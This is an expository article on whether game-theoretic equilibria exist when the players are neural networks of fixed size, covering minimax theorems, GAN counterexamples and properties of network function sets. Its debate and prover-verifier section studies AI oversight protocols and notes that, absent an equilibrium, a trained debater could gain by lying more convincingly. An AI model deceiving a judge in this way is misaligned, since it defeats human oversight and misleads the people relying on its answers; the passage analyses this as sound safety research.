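# Do equilibria exist when the players are neural networks of limited size?

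## Games, equilibria and networks of limited size

In game theory, an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that an equilibrium exists in every two-player game with opposed interests and finitely many options, provided that the players may choose at random. Machine-learning researchers routinely train neural networks against each other. For example, one network may produce images while another tries to tell them from photographs, or two language models may argue about a question before a judge. A player's options are the possible settings of its network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Because the architecture and the number of weights are fixed, each network can represent only a limited range of functions, called its capacity. Training also usually ends with one setting of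 the weights for each player, whereas von Neumann's theorem relies on players being able to choose at random among many. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a game between two such networks has an equilibrium.

### Equilibria in rock-paper-scissors

In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. A single number, the payoff, is then enough to describe an outcome: the maximiser wants it high and the minimiser wants it low. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win by the maximiser and −1 for a loss, the payoffs are:

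| Maximiser plays | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is one definite option, such as always playing rock. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. In an equilibrium (often "Nash equilibrium") each strategy is a best response to the other. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, write the condition as a pair of inequalities. If *F*(*w*, *θ*) is the payoff when the maximiser picks *w* and the minimiser picks *θ*, then (*w*\*, *θ*\*) is an equilibrium when

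$$F(w,\theta^*) \;\le\; F(w^*,\theta^*) \;\le\; F(w^*,\theta) \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } \theta.$$

No pair of pure strategies in the table meets this condition. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, so at least one player can always gain by switching.

The minimax gap puts a number on the failure. Suppose the maximiser must commit to a pure strategy first and the minimiser replies after seeing it. The maximiser loses whatever it picks, and the payoff is −1. If the minimiser commits first, the payoff is 1. The gap is the difference between the two outcomes, here 2:

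$$\text{gap} \;=\; \min_\theta \max_w F(w,\theta) \;-\; \max_w \min_\theta F(w,\theta).$$

It is never negative, because a player cannot do worse by seeing the opponent's choice first. It is zero when (*w*\*, *θ*\*) is a pure equilibrium, because *w*\* guarantees the maximiser at least *F*(*w*\*, *θ*\*) and *θ*\* limits the maximiser to at most that amount, whichever player commits first.

A game with no equilibrium in pure strategies can have one in mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws one before play. A player who picks rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each has an expected payoff of 0 against every opponent, and two such players are in equilibrium. The expected payoff at equilibrium is the value of the game. Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks*,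 recall that all equilibria of a finite zero-sum game have the same value, and that a player can take its strategy from any of them without coordinating with the opponent.

Requiring an exact equilibrium is often too strict. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating alone. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the best response is paper, which wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.3, for an expected gain of 0.1. This gain is the strategy's exploitability, and two players who both use the strategy form a 0.1-equilibrium. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) measures ε from the value of the game instead, which changes the number by at most a factor of two. A pure ε-equilibrium can exist only if the gap is at most 2ε. Rock-paper-scissors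 has a gap of 2, so a pure ε-equilibrium requires an ε of at least 1, which rock against rock achieves.

When the players are neural networks, a pure strategy is one fixed setting of the weights. This is still a pure strategy even if the network's outputs are random, like an image generator's. A mixed strategy draws a whole setting of the weights at random before play begins. A language model that samples each word afresh uses a third kind, which game theorists call a behavioural strategy.

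### What the existence theorems require

*On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) restates von Neumann's theorem geometrically: an equilibrium exists if each player chooses from a finite-dimensional simplex and the payoff is bilinear. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list. For rock-paper-scissors, it is a triangle whose corners are the pure strategies rock, paper and scissors. Bilinear means linear in each player's probabilities when the other's are held fixed, which is always true of expected payoffs.

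Sion's own theorem does not require linearity. Each player chooses a point from a set that is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points) and compact (in finitely many dimensions, bounded and including its boundary). The payoff must be continuous, concave in the maximiser's choice and convex in the minimiser's. Concavity means that the average of two of the maximiser's strategies yields at least the average of their payoffs, and convexity means that the average of two of the minimiser's strategies yields at most the average of theirs. The theorem also holds under slightly weaker assumptions, but the ones above are what matter for networks. Under them, there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses a single point, without randomising.

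A game can lack a pure equilibrium when its payoff has the wrong curvature. Suppose both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, with payoff (*x* − *y*)², so the maximiser wants *x* far from *y* and the minimiser wants them close. The sets are convex and compact, and the payoff is convex in *y*, as Sion's theorem requires. But it is also convex in *x*, where the theorem requires concavity. If the maximiser commits first, the minimiser copies the number and the payoff is 0. If the minimiser commits first, its best choice is 1/2, the maximiser replies with 0 or 1, and the payoff is 1/4. Because these payoffs differ, no pure equilibrium exists. If the maximiser instead tosses a fair coin between 0 and 1, the expected payoff is (*y*² + (1 − *y*)²)/2, which is never below 1/4. The maximiser can then guarantee 1/4 even when it commits first, and the minimiser can still play 1/2 without randomising.

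Irving Glicksberg's 1952 theorem covers mixing over a continuum of this kind. If both strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous, an equilibrium exists in mixed strategies, where a mixed strategy may be any probability distribution over the set. The payoff does not need to be convex or concave, because the distributions over a set always form a convex set and expected payoffs are linear in each distribution. The equilibrium may, however, spread its probability over infinitely many pure strategies.

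Allowing mixed strategies does not guarantee an equilibrium when the strategy sets are not compact. The lecture slides of MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) give the standard counterexample, a game in which two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins. Whatever distribution one player fixes, the other can name a number large enough to win with probability arbitrarily close to 1. The game therefore has no equilibrium, or even a reasonably close approximation to one.

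### The GAN game

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks. The generator *G* turns random noise *z* into a sample, for instance an image. The discriminator *D* takes a sample *x* and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that *x* is real. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014 with the payoff

$$F(w,\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D_w(x)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D_w(G_\theta(z))\big)\big],$$

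where *w* stands for the discriminator's weights and *θ* for the generator's. Training adjusts *w* to raise this number and *θ* to lower it. The first term is high when real data receive scores near 1, the second when generated samples receive scores near 0. A discriminator that never erred would bring the payoff to its maximum, 0.

If the players could choose any function and any distribution at all, the game would have a simple solution, which Princeton University's *The Minimax Principle II*, a chapter of lecture notes, derives in two steps. Hold the generator fixed, and let *p*<sub>g</sub> be the density of its samples. At each point *x* the discriminator should pick the number *y* that maximises *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) log *y* + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) log(1 − *y*). Setting the derivative to zero gives

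$$D^*(x) \;=\; \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}.$$

Substituting this into the payoff gives 2·JSD(*p*<sub>data</sub>, *p*<sub>g</sub>) − 2 log 2, which the generator has to minimise. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. At equilibrium, the generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and the payoff is −2 log 2, about −1.386.

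Later designs vary the payoff. Arora and colleagues replace the logarithm with a general "measuring function" *φ*, which is increasing and concave:

$$F(w,\theta) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\varphi(D_w(x))\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\varphi\big(1-D_w(G_\theta(z))\big)\big].$$

When generated and real samples have the same distribution, the discriminator still does best to answer 1/2, and the payoff is 2*φ*(1/2). Choosing *φ*(*t*) = *t* gives, up to a constant, the payoff of the Wasserstein GAN, a popular variant in which the payoff is the discriminator's average score on real data minus its average score on fakes.

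Real GANs lack the freedom that this derivation assumes. Oliehoek and colleagues point out that Goodfellow's proof concerns the space of probability densities, not the space of weights. The proof partly carries over to the realisable case, in which a generator of the allowed size can produce the data distribution and a discriminator of the allowed size can output the constant 1/2. That pair is then an equilibrium for the networks too. Outside this case, we have to rely on the existence theorems.

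### Weights and models

Von Neumann's and Glicksberg's theorems both rely on mixing, so Sion's theorem is the natural candidate for a single pair of networks. Gidel and colleagues find that the GAN game fails two of its conditions. The set of possible weights is not compact because it is unbounded, but capping the weights easily fixes this. The payoff is also not concave in *w* or convex in *θ*, because of the networks themselves.

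The maximiser's payoff may not be concave in the network's weights, even with only one hidden unit. Suppose the network computes *a*·tanh(*bx*), where *a* and *b* are its weights and tanh is a standard S-shaped function with tanh(−*x*) = −tanh(*x*). The settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) compute the same function because the two minus signs cancel. Their midpoint, (0, 0), computes the constant zero. If the maximiser's payoff is higher with tanh(*x*) than with zero, the average of two equally good settings is worse than either, which cannot happen with a concave payoff.

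The trouble disappears if one describes the strategies differently. Call the weights the parameters, and call the function or distribution that they encode the model. Gidel and colleagues rewrite the GAN payoff in terms of the models:

$$F(w,\theta) \;=\; \tilde F(D_w, q_\theta),$$

where *q*<sub>θ</sub> is the distribution of the generator's samples. This payoff is concave in the function *D*, because the logarithm is concave, and linear in the distribution *q*, because an expectation is linear in the distribution over which one takes it. So it has exactly the curvature that Sion requires.

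Here, the average of two discriminators takes the mean of their outputs at every *x*. The average of two generators draws each sample from one or the other with equal probability. If one generator always produces a picture of a cat and the other always produces a picture of a dog, their average produces a cat half the time and a dog half the time. Averaging their images pixel by pixel would instead yield a blur of cat and dog, and the payoff has no useful curvature under that kind of averaging.

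Describing strategies as models instead of weights creates a different problem, because the average of two models may not be a model that a network of the same size can represent. For example, the average of tanh(*x*) and tanh(3*x*) does not have the form *a*·tanh(*bx*), although a network with two hidden units can compute it. When the strategies are weights, the strategy set is convex (a box, once the weights are capped), but the payoff does not have the shape that Sion's theorem requires. When the strategies are models, the payoff has that shape, but the strategy set is not convex. The theorem therefore doesn't apply in either case, and Arora and colleagues note that one can turn rock-paper-scissors into a toy GAN with no pure equilibrium.

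Newer theory has not removed the need for this kind of curvature in general. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) proves that equilibria exist in games with continuous actions when each player's payoff is concave in its own action, and leaves games without that property to future work.

Glicksberg's theorem guarantees a mixed equilibrium over weights when the weights are capped and the payoff is continuous. Oliehoek and colleagues reach the same conclusion more simply. Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, of which there are only finitely many, so every GAN on a real machine is a finite game and von Neumann's theorem applies. The equilibrium may involve an enormous number of different networks.

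### Debate and prover-verifier games

The same question arises for two protocols proposed for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate, in which two AI agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not need to know about passports beforehand. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, Irving and colleagues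 hope that in every Nash equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and that self-play (training a model against copies of itself) can find approximate equilibria.

In a prover-verifier game, the prover gives an answer with supporting evidence, and the verifier, usually the weaker of the two, accepts or rejects it. Irving and colleagues treat a fixed verifier as the simplest step up from judging answers directly. To show that 8,051 is not prime, for example, the prover can offer the factors 83 and 97, and the verifier only has to multiply them. When the verifier is also a network in training, it earns reward for correct verdicts, and the prover earns reward for acceptance. This game need not be zero-sum, since both players gain when the verifier accepts a correct answer. It can also have useless equilibria. If the prover sends the same message whatever the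 question, the verifier can do no better than ignore it, and the prover then has no reason to improve its messages.

Theorists who study these protocols try to prove, under various assumptions about the players' powers, that every equilibrium is honest, meaning that the debater or prover gives the correct answer. Existence matters because such a theorem is trivially true of a game with no equilibria, so it gives no reason to expect honest answers in that game. At least one of the two debaters that training produces there could always do better with different weights, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it would do so by lying more effectively.

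Debate can have this problem even when the agents take turns and see every statement. Such a debate resembles chess, and finite games of that type have optimal pure strategies, but Irving and colleagues observe in a footnote that a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information act like one of imperfect information. A network too small to distinguish two positions has to treat them alike, just as a card player who cannot see the opponent's hand must play the same way whatever that hand is, and optimal play in card games often requires randomness.

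### Existence, computation and training

An equilibrium can exist even if we cannot compute it. Oliehoek and colleagues think we typically cannot compute even an ε-equilibrium of their finite version of the GAN game, because finding a best response means searching an enormous set of networks for the maximum of an irregular function. Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when best responses are available. The MIT slides cite a 2016 result by Elad Hazan and Tomer Koren on zero-sum games with two possible payoffs. For every *d* there is such a game, with complexity *d* on a standard scale from learning theory, in which an algorithm limited to querying payoffs and best responses needs a number of queries exponential in *d* to get within 1/4 of equilibrium.

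Training by gradient steps can miss an equilibrium even when it is easy to work out by hand. In the Princeton notes, the example is the payoff *xy*, where one player chooses *x* to minimise it and the other chooses *y* to maximise it. The equilibrium is (0, 0). Simultaneous gradient steps of size *η* replace *x* by *x* − *ηy* and *y* by *y* + *ηx*. The pair moves around the origin, nearly in a circle when *η* is very small, but each step multiplies its squared distance from the origin by 1 + *η*². With *η* = 0.1, the players are about 64 per cent further from equilibrium after a hundred steps than when they started.

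This makes real training runs hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues suggested that the absence of an equilibrium might cause some of the instability of GANs, and they may be right. But the *xy* game has an equilibrium and its players still circle without settling, so a run that fails to settle is poor evidence that no equilibrium exists.

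## When no single pair of networks is an equilibrium

A training run that doesn't settle proves little, so the evidence that an equilibrium may not exist comes from games small enough to solve on paper. In one game each network has a single weight, and in another the generator is linear and the data follow a normal distribution.

### Three points on a circle

Arora and colleagues place the real data at three points on a circle, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, each with probability 1/3. The generator's only parameter is an angle *θ*, and it always produces the point at that angle. The discriminator's only parameter is an angle *w*. It scores a point *τ* by the angle *d* between *τ* and *w*, measured in radians:

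$$D_w(\tau) \;=\; \exp\!\big(-10\,d(\tau,w)^2\big).$$

The score is a narrow bump. It is 1 at *w*, about 0.08 half a radian (29°) away, and practically zero at 120°. The payoff is the Wasserstein one, the average score on real data minus the score of the generated point:

$$F(w,\theta) \;=\; \tfrac13\big[D_w(0^\circ)+D_w(120^\circ)+D_w(240^\circ)\big] \;-\; D_w(\theta).$$

Arora and colleagues use this game to show that players who alternate best responses never converge. They do not compute the minimax gap. The calculation here is based on their definitions and omits negligible terms.

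Suppose the generator commits first. Wherever it puts its point, at least one real point is 120° or more away. The discriminator centres its bump there, which scores a third of the real data at 1 and the generated point at almost 0, so the payoff is 1/3. The discriminator cannot do better, because the bump is too narrow to cover two real points. If the discriminator commits first, the generator puts its point at the centre of the bump and scores 1, so the payoff is at most 1/3 − 1 = −2/3. The gap between the two payoffs is 1/3 − (−2/3) = 1, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

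The game has no good approximate pure equilibrium either. A pure ε-equilibrium needs a gap of at most 2ε, and the gap here is 1, so ε must be at least 1/2. That is large for a game whose payoffs range only from about −1 to 1/3. The players attain ε = 1/2 if the discriminator centres its bump on a real point and the generator sits 15° away, where the score is 1/2. The payoff is then −1/6. The discriminator could raise it by 1/2, to 1/3, by moving to another real point, and the generator could lower it by 1/2, to −2/3, by moving to the centre of the bump.

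An equilibrium does exist if both players can randomise. A generator that picks each of the three real points with probability 1/3 matches the data distribution exactly, so the payoff is 0 against every discriminator. A discriminator that centres its bump on a random real point guarantees a payoff of at least 0, because its average score is 1/3 on the real data and at most 1/3 anywhere on the circle. The value of the game is therefore 0, and the two mixed strategies form an equilibrium, much as in rock-paper-scissors.

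The value also divides the gap between the players. Having to commit to one setting costs the generator 1/3 and the discriminator 2/3. The discriminator's loss is partly an artefact of the example, because an ordinary network could give every point the same score and so guarantee 0 without mixing. If we add that option, the gap shrinks to 1/3, all of it due to the generator. (Best responses can still cycle in a variant whose generator produces three points at once, although that game does have an equilibrium.)

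### A generator that is too narrow

The circle game is artificial, but the same failure occurs with a much more ordinary distribution. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, take data from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ* greater than 1, written N(0, *σ*²). In the one-dimensional case, the generator turns noise *z* from N(0, 1) into *sz* + *u*. The shift *u* can be any number, but the scale *s* must lie between −1 and 1. The samples therefore follow N(*u*, *s*²), which is always narrower than the data. The restriction resembles spectral normalisation, a common training technique that limits how far a layer of a network can stretch its input. The discriminator is any 1-Lipschitz function, meaning that its slope never exceeds 1 in either direction, and the payoff is again the Wasserstein one:

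$$F(D;s,u) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\,D(X) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\,D(sZ+u).$$

Farnia and Ozdaglar prove that this game has no equilibrium but do not calculate a gap. We calculate one here for *σ* = 2, starting with the generator's best choice if it commits first. We can take *s* to be positive, because −*s* gives the same distribution. We can also produce a real value 2*z* and a generated value *sz* + *u* from the same noise *z*. The values of a 1-Lipschitz function at these two points differ by at most |2*z* − *sz* − *u*|, so no discriminator's payoff can exceed the average of this distance. By a standard result on optimal transport, the best discriminator in one dimension achieves exactly this average. The average is smallest when *u* = 0 and *s* = 1, where it equals the average of |*z*|, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80.

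The best discriminator against this generator is *D*(*x*) = |*x*|. Real values have an average absolute value of 1.60 and generated ones 0.80, so |*x*| scores the difference, 0.80, which is the highest score possible for any discriminator. To match this score, a discriminator must have slope 1 between *z* and 2*z* for every positive *z*, and slope −1 on the negative side. Only |*x*|, with or without an added constant, has these slopes.

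The pair is not an equilibrium. The discriminator |*x*| gives high scores to points far from zero, because the real data are more spread out than the samples. The generator cannot spread its samples any further, but it can move all of them to one side:

| Shift *u* | Payoff against \|*x*\| |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | −0.42 |
| 10 | −8.40 |

No other pair can be an equilibrium. In a pure equilibrium, the generator's strategy must be optimal when it commits first, and here the only such strategies are *u* = 0 with a scale of 1 or −1. The discriminator must then be |*x*| plus a constant, but against that discriminator the generator gains by shifting. The argument also holds if shifts are limited to between, say, −0.1 and 0.1, so the lack of an equilibrium doesn't depend on *u* having an unlimited range.

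If the discriminator commits first, it can guarantee itself 0 by choosing a constant function, but no more. Suppose the generator keeps *s* = 1 and draws *u* at random from N(0, 3). Its samples then follow N(0, 4), exactly like the data, because the sum of independent normal variables is normal and their variances add. Every discriminator's payoff therefore averages 0 over these shifts, so at least one shift gives 0 or less. The gap is 0.80, or (*σ* − 1)√(2/π) in general, so in any pair of pure strategies at least one player can gain 0.40 or more by switching. Drawing *u* from N(0, 3) also closes the gap, because it holds every discriminator to an average of 0. This random generator and a constant discriminator form a mixed equilibrium.

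Farnia and Ozdaglar's own proof takes a different route and also rules out local equilibria. For any permitted *s* and *u*, the real data are denser than the samples everywhere except on one interval, which runs from −1.36 to 1.36 when *σ* = 2, *s* = 1 and *u* = 0. The best discriminator has slope −1 to the left of the interval and slope 1 to the right, and is convex throughout. The average score of the samples is therefore convex in the shift *u*, and the payoff, which subtracts that score, is concave in *u*. This payoff has no minimum in *u*, not even a local one, so the generator can always gain against a best-responding discriminator by making a small change to *u*, the kind of change gradient training makes.

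### The theorem's other cases

The full theorem covers data of any dimension, drawn from N(0, *σ*²*I*), which has the same spread *σ* > 1 in every direction. The generator is *Wz* + *u*, where the matrix *W* cannot stretch any vector (its largest singular value is at most 1). Under these assumptions, Farnia and Ozdaglar find no equilibrium in three families of GANs, though the Wasserstein result holds only for one-dimensional data and noise.

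f-GANs generalise Goodfellow's original design by allowing measures of difference other than the Jensen-Shannon divergence, each defined by a convex function *f*. Here the theorem assumes that data and noise have the same dimension, that the discriminator can be any function, and that *t*²*f*″(*t*) never decreases as *t* grows. For the original GAN this quantity is *t*/(*t* + 1), which meets the condition. Again, the best discriminator gives higher scores to samples farther from the centre. With *σ* = 2 and samples from N(0, 1), *D*\* is 1/3 at *x* = 0 and 0.94 at *x* = 3. The generator can therefore gain by moving its samples outwards if the discriminator stays fixed.

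The remaining family is the second-order Wasserstein GAN, which measures squared distances. Its discriminator scores a real point by *D*(*x*), but a generated point by

$$D^c(x) \;=\; \max_{x'}\big[D(x') - \tfrac12(x-x')^2\big].$$

The theorem holds here when the discriminator can be any function suited to this cost, even if data and noise differ in dimension. It also holds when the discriminator is quadratic (*ax*² + *bx* in one dimension), and then there are no local equilibria either. The quadratic version is the closest to a game between two small networks, because each player chooses only two numbers, and it is easy to check by hand. For *σ* = 2, the best discriminator against *s* = 1 and *u* = 0 is *x*²/4, which gives a generated point *x* a score of *x*²/2. If the generator keeps *s* = 1 but changes *u*, the payoff is 1 − (1 + *u*²)/2, or 1/2 − *u*²/2. This is highest at *u* = 0, where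 an equilibrium would need it to be lowest.

In all the other cases only the generator is limited, so restricting one player is enough to remove the equilibrium. The proofs depend only on which distributions the generator can produce. A cap on the size of the weights restricts these distributions, and without it a linear generator would choose *s* = *σ* and reproduce the data. Having too few weights can also restrict them, as in the circle game, where one angle has to represent three points.

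### Equilibria that survive the limits

The 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the paper under a more cautious title, *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?* The question suits its results better, since Farnia and Ozdaglar also identify games that have an equilibrium. In the realisable case, where the generator can reproduce the data, the original GAN has an equilibrium in which the generator does so and the discriminator is constant. Their Proposition 1 extends this result to every f-GAN and Wasserstein GAN. A constant score is the discriminator's best response to a perfect generator, and against a constant score the payoff doesn't depend on the generator, so neither player can gain by changing.

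Farnia and Ozdaglar doubt that this case is very useful. In practice the "data distribution" is a finite training set, and a generator that reproduces it exactly has memorised it. Techniques such as spectral normalisation are meant to prevent memorisation. In the paper's training runs, the estimated distance to the data never reached zero.

With finitely many samples, an equilibrium can fail to exist even when the generator could represent the true source of the data. Zhang (2022), in *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes*, studies a generator that filters random noise into a signal, where the real signal comes from a filter of the same kind. The discriminator chooses a direction and compares the average squared size of real and generated signals along it. The payoff is the square of the difference. With finitely many samples of each, the two sets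 of statistics always differ in some direction, with probability one, and the discriminator can choose that direction. But the generator can then rescale its filter until the difference there is zero, which makes the discriminator prefer another direction, so no pair is an equilibrium. Zhang also shows that an equilibrium does exist for a family of discriminators that respects the signal's symmetry under shifts in time, and that its generator approaches the true one as the number of samples grows.

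An equilibrium can also exist when the generator cannot match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar's Remark 1 reverses the inequalities of the bell-curve game, so that the data have *σ* below 1 and the generator's scale must be at least 1. The generator's samples are therefore always too wide. Its best choice is again *s* = 1 and *u* = 0, but the best discriminator is now −|*x*|, which rewards points near zero. Against this discriminator, the generator does best by keeping its samples as close to zero as it can. *s* = 1 with *u* = 0 already does that, so the pair is an equilibrium. For *σ* = 1/2 its payoff is about 0.40, so the discriminator still tells real from generated data, and the generator cannot prevent it. The remark also covers the second-order Wasserstein GAN.

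The two bell-curve games differ in whether mixing helps. Randomising over shifts makes a distribution wider, which helps a generator that is too narrow but not one that is too wide. In any game, a mixture's payoff is an average of its members' payoffs, so if no single network improves on a pure equilibrium, no mixture does either. A pure equilibrium can therefore exist only if allowing the players to mix would not improve either one's guaranteed payoff. This condition can hold for small networks and fail for large ones. The negative results here are all counterexamples in small, tractable games, and they leave open how often games between networks of practical size lack an equilibrium.

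### Why averages of networks fall outside the set

Sion's theorem would apply to these games if the set of models each player can represent were convex, because that set would then contain all the averages that mixing provides. The narrow generator's set is not convex, because it contains N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1) but not their half-and-half mixture, which has two humps and so is not a normal distribution.

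Convexity almost always fails for the set of functions that networks compute, as opposed to the set of distributions that generators produce. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that a fixed architecture's set of functions can be convex only if its activation function (the non-linear function applied at each hidden unit, such as tanh) is a polynomial, and none of the usual activation functions is.

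A network with one input, 100 hidden tanh units and one output has 301 weights: three for each hidden unit and a final constant. Petersen and colleagues show that if the set of functions it can compute were convex, the set could contain at most 301 linearly independent functions (functions none of which is a weighted sum of the others). But the network can compute tanh(*x*), tanh(*x* − 1), tanh(*x* − 2) and so on, each with a single hidden unit, and these infinitely many functions are linearly independent. The set is therefore not convex. Adding units doesn't change this, because the maximum rises but stays finite.

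Petersen and colleagues show that the set is not even nearly convex for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks with one output, when distance means the largest difference at any input. For any tolerance, some average of permitted networks is further than that from every permitted network. This is because multiplying a network's output by 1,000 gives another network of the same size. If an average is 0.001 away from the nearest permitted network, multiplying the outputs of the averaged networks by 1,000 gives an average that is 1 away.

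This stronger result has limited relevance to games because it relies on unlimited output weights. A GAN discriminator's scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot be scaled up in this way. For these discriminators, the averages may all lie close to permitted networks, in which case mixing would add little. A lack of convexity also does not prove that an equilibrium is missing. The game in Remark 1 has an equilibrium even though its distributions do not form a convex set.

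### Why a best response may not exist

The set of functions may also fail to be closed, meaning that a sequence of functions in the set can converge to a function outside it. A player's payoff may then approach a maximum that no permitted network reaches. In that case the player has no best response, so there is no exact equilibrium, just as in the game of naming the larger number.

ReLU networks, whose hidden units compute max(*t*, 0), give a simple example. Two units can compute

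$$D_n(x) \;=\; n\max(x+\tfrac1n,\,0) \;-\; n\max(x,\,0),$$

which is 0 up to −1/*n*, climbs in a straight line to 1 at *x* = 0, and stays there. Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, describe what happens as *n* grows: the two units collapse into a step, while the weights go to infinity. A ReLU network cannot compute the step itself, because its functions are continuous.

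For example, suppose real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and generated points evenly between −1 and 0. The discriminator's scores lie between 0 and 1, and the game uses the Wasserstein payoff. The payoff of *D*<sub>n</sub> is then 1 − 1/(2*n*), which is 0.95 for *n* = 10 and 0.995 for *n* = 100. A discriminator would have to jump at zero to reach 1, so it can always improve by making the ramp steeper, but the gains soon become negligible. Non-closedness can rule out an exact best response, but for any ε > 0 there is still a response whose payoff is within ε of the supremum.

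Whether a set is closed depends on how one measures distance. The average error of *D*<sub>n</sub>, compared with the step, shrinks to zero. Its largest error does not, because just to the left of zero the ramp is near 1 and the step is 0. The known results for common activation functions are:

| Hidden units | By average error | By largest error |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, sigmoid, softplus and other smooth functions | not closed | not closed |
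| ReLU, one hidden layer | not closed | closed |
| ReLU, two hidden layers | not closed | not closed in general |

Most of the table comes from Petersen and colleagues, who conjectured that the set of functions computed by deeper ReLU networks of a fixed size is also closed when distance is measured by the largest error. Martinet and Bungert disproved this for networks with at least two inputs and hidden layers of four and six units. They gave a sequence of such networks that converges to a continuous function, which a larger ReLU network can compute but one of the original size cannot.

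Some reasonable tasks still have optimal networks. Kassing (2026), in *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property*, reviews results on fitting a continuous target with the smallest squared error. ReLU networks with one hidden layer always have a best fit. Sequences of these networks can converge in average error to functions outside the set, but those functions have jumps, and some continuous network fits the target better. Networks with smooth activations may have no best fit, even for a target as simple as *x*². Kassing then constructs a continuous target on a square for which a small ReLU network with two hidden layers has no best fit. Along one family of ramps with steepness *t*, the squared error exceeds that of a step the network cannot represent by 25/(8*t*) + 19*M*/(12*t*²), where *M* is a fixed constant of the target, so every increase in steepness reduces the error.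 These results concern squared error and do not carry over directly to GAN payoffs, but a player looking for a best response to a fixed opponent faces the same kind of problem.

Even with a finite training set, an optimum may not exist. *Does a sparse ReLU network training problem always admit an optimum?* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of losses, an optimum exists for every choice of training targets exactly when the set of output vectors the network can produce on the given inputs is closed. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy after a softmax, falls outside that class. It has no optimum even on a single training example, whatever the architecture, because the network can always lower the loss by giving the correct class a higher probability.

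Capping the weights solves all of these problems. Petersen and colleagues prove that when the weights are bounded and the activation function is continuous, the set of functions the networks can compute is compact, whether distance is measured by average error or by largest error. A player with a continuous payoff then always has a best response. They also show that without a cap, training can push the weights to grow without limit. This happens when a target has no best approximation and the networks approach the smallest possible error.

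A cap doesn't make the set of networks convex, because the average of two networks can still need more hidden units than either of them has. In the circle game both parameters are angles, so neither can grow without bound, and every strategy has a best response. But the players can't average their strategies, because a mixture of three points can't be replaced by a single point, nor a mixture of three bumps by a single bump.

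## How a mixture of networks restores an approximate equilibrium

In the circle game, three points and three bumps were enough to restore the equilibrium that single networks lacked. Arora and colleagues prove a similar result for a broad class of GANs. A finite list of generators, from which one is drawn at random, comes within ε of an equilibrium against discriminators of limited size. They first show that an optimal mixture exists, though it may involve infinitely many networks, and then that a random sample of networks from that mixture does nearly as well.

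### An optimal mixture exists

Let the discriminator draw its weights *w* from a distribution *μ*, and let the generator draw its weights *θ* from a distribution *ν*. The expected payoff is

$$F(\mu,\nu) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim\mu,\;\theta\sim\nu}\big[F(w,\theta)\big].$$

As with any mixed strategies, this is linear in *μ* and in *ν*, however irregularly *F* depends on the weights.

Glicksberg's theorem gives a mixed equilibrium if the weights are capped and the payoff is continuous. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, sets out a proof that uses finite games. The proof divides each player's set of weights into small cells and picks one network from each. Because the payoff is continuous and the weights are capped, the cells can be made small enough that switching between networks in the same cell changes the payoff by at most *α*. The game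 between the chosen networks is finite, so it has a mixed equilibrium, and in the full game neither player can gain more than 2*α* by leaving it. Repeating this with smaller and smaller cells gives a sequence of mixed strategies. Some subsequence converges, and its limit is an exact equilibrium.

Without a cap on the weights, finitely many small cells cannot cover the set, so the proof fails at its first step. The original GAN payoff is also a problem, because log *t* falls to minus infinity as a score *t* approaches 0. Arora and colleagues mention the common remedy of using log(*δ* + (1 − *δ*)*t*) instead. With *δ* = 0.01, this function stays between about −4.6 and 0.

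### A small sample does nearly as well

An optimal mixture of infinitely many networks has little practical use. Lipton and Young showed in *Simple Strategies for Large Zero-Sum Games with Applications to Complexity Theory* (1994) that a short list of pure strategies can replace such a mixture with only a small loss. Ingo Althöfer found the same result independently.

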